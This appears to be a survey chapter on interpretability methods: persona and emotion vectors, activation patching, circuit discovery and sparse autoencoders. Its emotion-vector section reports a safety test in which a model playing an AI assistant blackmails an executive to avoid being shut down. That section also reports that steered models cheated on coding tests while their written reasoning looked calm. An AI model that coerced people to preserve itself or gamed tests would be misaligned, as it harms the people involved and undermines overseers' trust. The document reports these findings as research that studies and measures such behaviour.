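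Steering that works in one model may not work in another. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not work reliably in a related model trained to reason at length. In a small set of trials, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed an answer without spoiling the text.

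### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to character traits, including evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making things up). They called the results persona vectors. Their pipeline starts from a plain-language description of the trait and needs no hand-labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents the vectors as a way to monitor and control a model's character without retraining it.

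Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied a version of the procedure to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. For each trait, they wrote prompts that encourage it and prompts that discourage it, and had the model respond to both. One prompt concerned a neighbour's lost wallet, and the evil response was to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that failed on either. To get the vector, they averaged the activations over the words of each remaining response, then over all the responses of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They tested the vector by adding it while the model answered 20 new neutral prompts.

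They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest pointed in quite different directions from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical). This suggests that the later training that turns a model into an assistant adjusts traits already present. The evil vector reached its full effect early in pretraining, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end.

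Chen and colleagues also proposed adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning it. If the training examples encourage sycophancy and the vector already supplies it, training builds less sycophancy into the weights. Developers then remove the vector before using the model. Chen and Arditi recommended this "preventative steering" in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

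MMLU proved too narrow to catch changes in how models respond to harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy and measured how often each then complied with such requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest setting of the hallucination vector left the trait score at 77%, but compliance on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4%. Part of that drop may be a repair, since fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened the model's refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy vector cut the trait score to 28%, while compliance rose from 8% to 12% on the same benchmark and fell slightly on another. MMLU scores moved by about two points at most as the steering strength varied, too little to indicate either change. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small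 Llama shifts are less certain than the large drop in Qwen.

### Emotion concepts and the blackmail test

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes similar vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back through the model and extracted each emotion's characteristic pattern of activations.

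The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one check, a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, and only the dose changed between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers then studied a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's earlier safety tests, which researchers have also examined with another tool, the Jacobian lens. The model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads in the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. Alex could therefore threaten to expose the affair to avoid being shut down.

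The "desperate" vector first activated when the model read desperate-sounding emails, such as one in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again as the model, writing as Alex, reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal once Alex went back to routine emails.

The researchers steered with the vector to test whether it contributed to the decision. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time in such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." Steering moderately toward anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly toward it led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts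 to blackmail.

Steering with the same "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly, while steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so the text showed no sign of desperation.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result for Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs on one prompt. Steering along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" raised or lowered the blackmail rate. The decision to blackmail could also be read from a direction in the activations, but standard steering along that second direction gave no useful control.

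These experiments are good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but it is less certain that their names describe them accurately. Stories about desperate people also tend to involve urgency and high stakes, so the vector may capture some of both, just as the vectors in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues captured the topic of their examples.

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for internal patterns that influence Claude's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's, and it states that the results do not establish whether Claude has any subjective experience. The "desperate" vector was active for the predicaments of both the officer and Alex, who are characters in a story that the model was reading or writing.

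## Finding cause: patching, ablation and circuits

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, so researchers also change activations and check whether the answer changes. In steering, the researcher picks the direction and strength of the change, while in activation patching, the researcher inserts a value the model computed on another prompt.

### Swapping one activation

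Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. On the John-and-Mary prompt, they work like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save the activations. The model favours "Mary".
2. Run an altered prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. The model favours "John".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

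If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", that head's output carries information about the difference between the prompts, and later parts of the model use it. Repeating the last step for all 144 heads shows which ones matter most. The usual score is

score = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

where each term is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in that run. Suppose the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the altered run and −2.1 in the patched run. The score is (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so this head alone restores a fifth of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect, and a negative score means that the head pushes towards the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities partly because probabilities can miss heads of this negative kind.

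The choice of altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. Neither experiment finds components that behave the same way on the original prompt and the altered one.

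Some researchers have altered the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of changing a word. In GPT-2 XL, results from this method suggested that factual recall depends heavily on MLP layers around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the prompt's subject with another, the peak in the measured effect at those layers largely disappeared. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend swapping words.

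Researchers can also patch in the other direction, placing an altered activation in the clean run. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, and spoiling one tests whether the behaviour needs it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss a head that matters. If a later component needs input from both head A and head B, restoring A alone does nothing, but spoiling A breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A repairs the behaviour, but spoiling A alone does nothing.

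### Ablation, paths and gradients

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers have to decide what to put in its place:

- **Zero ablation** sets the component's output to zero. Later layers may rely on its usual average output, so this can do unrelated damage.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. It removes what varies between those prompts, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is copying a name.
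- **Resample ablation** uses the component's output on another prompt, which is the same as patching an altered activation into a clean run.

All of these interventions change what every later component receives. If patching head A changes the answer, A may affect the logits directly or only through head B. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing A's output only where one chosen component receives it.

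Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection it tests, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference would change if each activation changed slightly:

estimated effect = (altered activation − clean activation) · gradient

Attribution patching takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Its estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly from one activation to the other, which is often untrue. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and found a fairly weak match (*R*² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the exact values. A later version, integrated gradients, averages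 the gradient over several steps between the clean and altered inputs, which is slower but more accurate.

### Induction heads

The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions Ada Byron and later reaches "Ada" again. At "Byron", the previous-token head has already added information about "Ada" to the residual stream. When the text reaches the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the key at "Byron" because of that information. The induction head then copies "Byron" forward and raises the logit for "Byron" as the next word.

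In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues introduced a test for induction heads that uses a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared, and raise that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, the model can't predict the repeat by remembering a familiar phrase.

### The John-and-Mary circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues found induction heads playing a different role in a circuit of 26 attention heads. Working backwards from the logits, they first patched only each head's direct path to the logits, using the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The three heads that contributed most to the correct answer directed an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output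 if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then patched the paths leading into those heads' queries, found four more heads that mattered, and continued back towards the input. They sorted the heads into seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does on the John-and-Mary prompt |
|---|---|
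| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals where it was |
| Previous-token | At the word after the first "John", records that "John" came before |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that record to signal the same position |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", picks up the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
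| Negative name mover | At "to", lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers are removed |

The "S" stands for subject, here John. The signal about John contains both the name and its position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. One test was for faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. In the whole model, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, averaged over many such sentences. When they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of that difference remained.

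To be complete, a circuit must also respond as the whole model does when parts are removed. The researchers tested this by removing the same group of heads from both and comparing the results. The gap was small when they removed random groups or all the heads of one kind, but when they searched for the groups that produced the largest gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out some of the ways the model can do the task.

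Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original difference.

The circuit also covers only attention. The researchers left the MLP layers running throughout, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

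Because the circuit finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledged that someone could have come up with this test without knowing the circuit.

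### Backup heads

When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. Tom McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the "hydra effect". Heimersheim and Nanda cite the McGrath team's estimate that backups replace about 70% of what is lost. If so, removing a component would reveal only about 30% of its contribution.

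*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing only her throw doesn't change the outcome. The solution is to hold back Billy's rock as well.

In a network, this means freezing later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With later components frozen, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to freeze, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices.

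### Automating the search

Finding the John-and-Mary circuit took extensive manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated much of the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and ablates one connection at a time. If the model's output probabilities barely change, ACDC deletes the connection. Other methods rank connections by attribution patching, or use training to learn which connections to keep. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, collects 13 such algorithms. These algorithms return a set of components and connections, but a researcher still has to work out what each one does. Researchers can also build circuits from learned features instead of whole heads and layers.

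*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for these methods. Its tasks include the John-and-Mary sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark takes a method's ranking of connections, builds circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of them, and measures faithfulness at each size. One of its two scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

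On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, where lower scores are better, a random ranking scored 0.75, exact patching 0.02 and an approximation of it, attribution patching with integrated gradients, 0.03. But in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and the approximation 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark.

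Newer methods have since overtaken it. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora et al., 2026) ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that their method, which learns which sets of components to patch together, beat Arora and colleagues' published circuits on the same measure. They also introduced two stricter tests. Removing a circuit should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and it should do little damage to other tasks. A circuit that passes a faithfulness test can still fail the first of these if backup components take over, and the second if it consists of general-purpose parts.

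### Several circuits for one behaviour

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers carry out the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the John-and-Mary circuit, which had originally scored 87%. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices pushed scores below zero. Scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average could still fail on many of them.

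Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation method, because the method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes even the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute this. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name comes next.

More than one circuit can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logic gates. Many of these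 explanations describe different algorithms, so they can't all be correct accounts of the same computation. Larger networks had more valid explanations, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit that could do the John-and-Mary task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both scored 100% but had only 96 connections in common. Over 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Searches without the penalty also produced very different circuits, with 20 connections in common.

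Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit as *the* mechanism behind a task. Their results also suggest that the circuits may have a common core. The 11 shared connections alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%. Removing those three from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing, and new searches that excluded them found no circuits with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers still don't consider the three essential. Removing any one from the full model made almost no difference, and they found good circuits that used none of the three when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

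Stricter requirements can also make circuits more alike. One method found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to get the names right. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models, with common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but each worked about as well on the others' inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers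 trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

They also found that a common shortcut in evaluation can hide these differences. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, researchers in many studies keep all of that head's outgoing connections when they test the circuit. The shortcut raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

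The evidence from language models therefore casts more doubt on the exact list of connections than on the general account of what a circuit does. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a model. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to use a circuit as proof of how a model reached a decision. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines that case by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis, and concludes that circuit-level evidence isn't robust to these changes.

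### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

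They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform well when everything else was mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

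The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes. One neuron in the earliest MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the mark's type to the final token. The model uses this information to predict the matching closing mark.

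Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A prediction like this is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it concerns prompts the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

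Making a model sparse without changing its total size makes it worse at predicting text. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Increasing a sparse model's total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both ability and interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Circuits for more complex tasks were also less tidy, and a researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true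 of an ordinary model.

To apply the approach to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The ordinary model in both experiments had only four layers.

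## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse model takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't explain the models people already use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that can be trained on an existing model's activations without changing the model. It learns to reconstruct the activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. If the model stores features in superposition, the SAE should separate them. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already chosen, but an SAE trains on activations from ordinary text and can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

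### From activations to features and back

The first of an SAE's two layers, the encoder, takes the list of activations at one token position, *x*, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*E* is a matrix of weights and *b* holds an offset for each feature. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

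Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The reconstruction *x̂* is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset *c*. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily they count. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than activations could copy *x* perfectly and reveal nothing about it.

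Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) and no offsets. C is the "this text is French" direction from the earlier example. If the rows of *E* are (1, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), multiplying them by the activations gives −1, −1 and 5, and ReLU turns these into *f* = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activations exactly. Strengths of (3, 4, 0), which use A and B instead of C, would also give an exact match. But with λ = 1, the loss would be 7, compared with 5 for C alone, so training favours the single feature.

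### What the variants fix

The L1 penalty makes the strengths too small. Lowering C from 5 to 4.5 gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6), which adds 0.25 to the error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed one remedy for the penalty's side effects, and two other designs are now common:

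- **TopK** SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs give each feature its own learned threshold. Strengths above it stay as they are and those below become zero. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so C costs the same at 5 as at 4.5.

Both designs can produce features that fire on a large share of tokens and often seem to have no particular meaning. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens by adding a penalty on frequent firing.

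A harder problem is feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "snake" as (0, 1), so that the word "snake" produces (1, 1). Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. One feature pointing along the diagonal can rebuild the same activation with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of about 1.41. Training can therefore produce a "snake" feature that has absorbed the first letter, and a "starts with S" feature that fires on other S words but not on "snake". Someone using the second feature to find S words would miss "snake" without any warning. Penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength doesn't fix this, because one active feature still gets a smaller penalty than two.

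Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, arrange their features in nested groups, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. The smallest group has too few features to include one for "snake", so its "starts with S" feature has to fire on that word too.

### Naming features and scoring the names

Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't name it. To name a feature, researchers first look at the passages on which it is strongest. If the top 20 all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the name is easy to choose. When there are thousands or millions of features, a language model writes descriptions from these passages, and researchers check how well each description predicts its feature's activity, much as Transluce did for neurons.

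Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict a feature's strength on 540 tokens from the description alone, then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, asking a model only to pick out the passages that make the feature fire. Claude also used descriptions to judge whether a feature or neuron made a given output token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

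A feature can score well and still fire on the wrong tokens or miss some of the right ones. Bricken and colleagues examined both errors in a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active. A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly is thus least reliable for weak activations. The feature also missed the common prefix "al-" ("the"), on which a second Arabic feature fired.

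Average interpretability scores can mislead too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an SAE could have a high average because thousands of its rare features were clear, even if the few that fired constantly made no sense. They recommended also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it fires.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

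*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023) and a study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (October 2023) brought SAEs to wide attention. The Anthropic team trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

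It was unclear whether this would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) reported SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving nearly 12 million that were.

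One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude altered in this way.

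Another feature seems to represent errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs. Raising its strength on correct code made the model invent an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. The SAE's training did not use the feature's effect on the model's output, so these two interventions are independent evidence that the feature represents code errors.

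The researchers also found features related to deception, sycophancy and biological weapons. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

### Gemma Scope 2 and turn-averaged SAEs

Outside researchers can't train SAEs on Claude, because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and its SAEs have between about 16,000 and 1 million features. Some are tuned for the chat models. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still haven't agreed on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality.

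All these SAEs describe one token at a time. With 128 active features per token, a 250-token conversation gives 32,000 feature strengths to read, and many of them concern spelling or grammar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trains the SAE to rebuild that average. If the conversation has ten turns, this leaves 1,280 strengths to read. Averaging cancels much of what varies from word to word and keeps what persists, such as topic and tone.

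The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest token-level features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while a turn-averaged feature was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked such examples by hand, but they also had Claude judge 2,000 turns. Claude preferred the turn-averaged list as the more complete description 79.7% of the time over a list based on each token-level feature's highest strength in the turn. The token-level list was better for telling turns apart. Claude picked the right text out of ten 95.0% of the time with that list and 73.9% with the turn-averaged one, presumably because unusual words make a text easier to identify.

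### Are these the model's own features?

Many researchers hoped SAEs would recover a fixed list of the concepts a model uses. McDougall and colleagues call the directions an SAE learns "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is thought to have. Several results suggest latents and features can differ considerably.

The list of features depends on how many the researcher asks for. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. They called this feature splitting and suggested that a small SAE summarizes finer features. That is a reasonable interpretation of the base64 case, but it doesn't establish how large an SAE should be, and absorption shows that a larger list isn't always cleaner. More training data may not help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in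 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measured absorption rate in one set of SAEs was about 11% after training on 5 million examples and 34% after 300 million.

The list also changes when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

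Removing stable features damaged the reconstructions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features were more likely to mention fragments of words (39% against 11%). But together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided a shared region in different ways. A concept with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, could cause this, because many pairs of axes describe a circle equally well.

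Researchers can check whether an SAE has found the true features only when they have made the data themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that three of four leading designs recovered just 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. A plausible label doesn't guarantee them either. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, got believable automatic descriptions from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

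The reconstructions also leave out information the model uses. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real MLP activations with their SAE's output, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to its predictions. An SAE with 131,072 features kept 94.5%, but that was for a single layer of a very small model. In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

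### A test against simple probes

Smith and colleagues argued that an imperfect SAE would still be worth having if it could do something that simpler methods couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, where they expected an SAE to have an advantage. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that uses every activation.

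They took 4,046 training prompts from a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other ways of making harmless prompts look dangerous. The researchers read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

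A linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the reverse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the original SAE's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task.

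Other comparisons gave similar results, so the evidence isn't limited to one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with standard ones across many datasets. The SAE probes did worse on average, even in the conditions where the team had expected them to help. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong alternative method. Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but nine months later it released Gemma Scope 2 as a tool for studying odd behaviour in models.

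### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs can accept all of this, because the comparison used a probe for which researchers had already decided to look for harmful requests and collected thousands of labelled examples. An SAE is most useful before that stage, when a researcher has a strange transcript and no hypothesis.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the probes, so the SAE helped improve the results of the probes that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, for instance by checking which passages of ordinary text a linear probe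 scored highest. An SAE may therefore not have been needed to find the question-mark problem, though researchers need labelled data to train a probe they can inspect this way.

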